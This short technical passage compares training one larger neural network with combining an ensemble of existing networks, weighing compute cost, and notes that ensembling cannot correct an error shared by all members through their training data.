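A single larger network is preferable when there is enough computation to train one that matches the ensemble, since the ensemble then has no clear advantage in accuracy or robustness. If several trained networks already exist, combining them takes much less computation than training a new one.

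None of the three is a remedy for a mistake that all the members share because of their training data.
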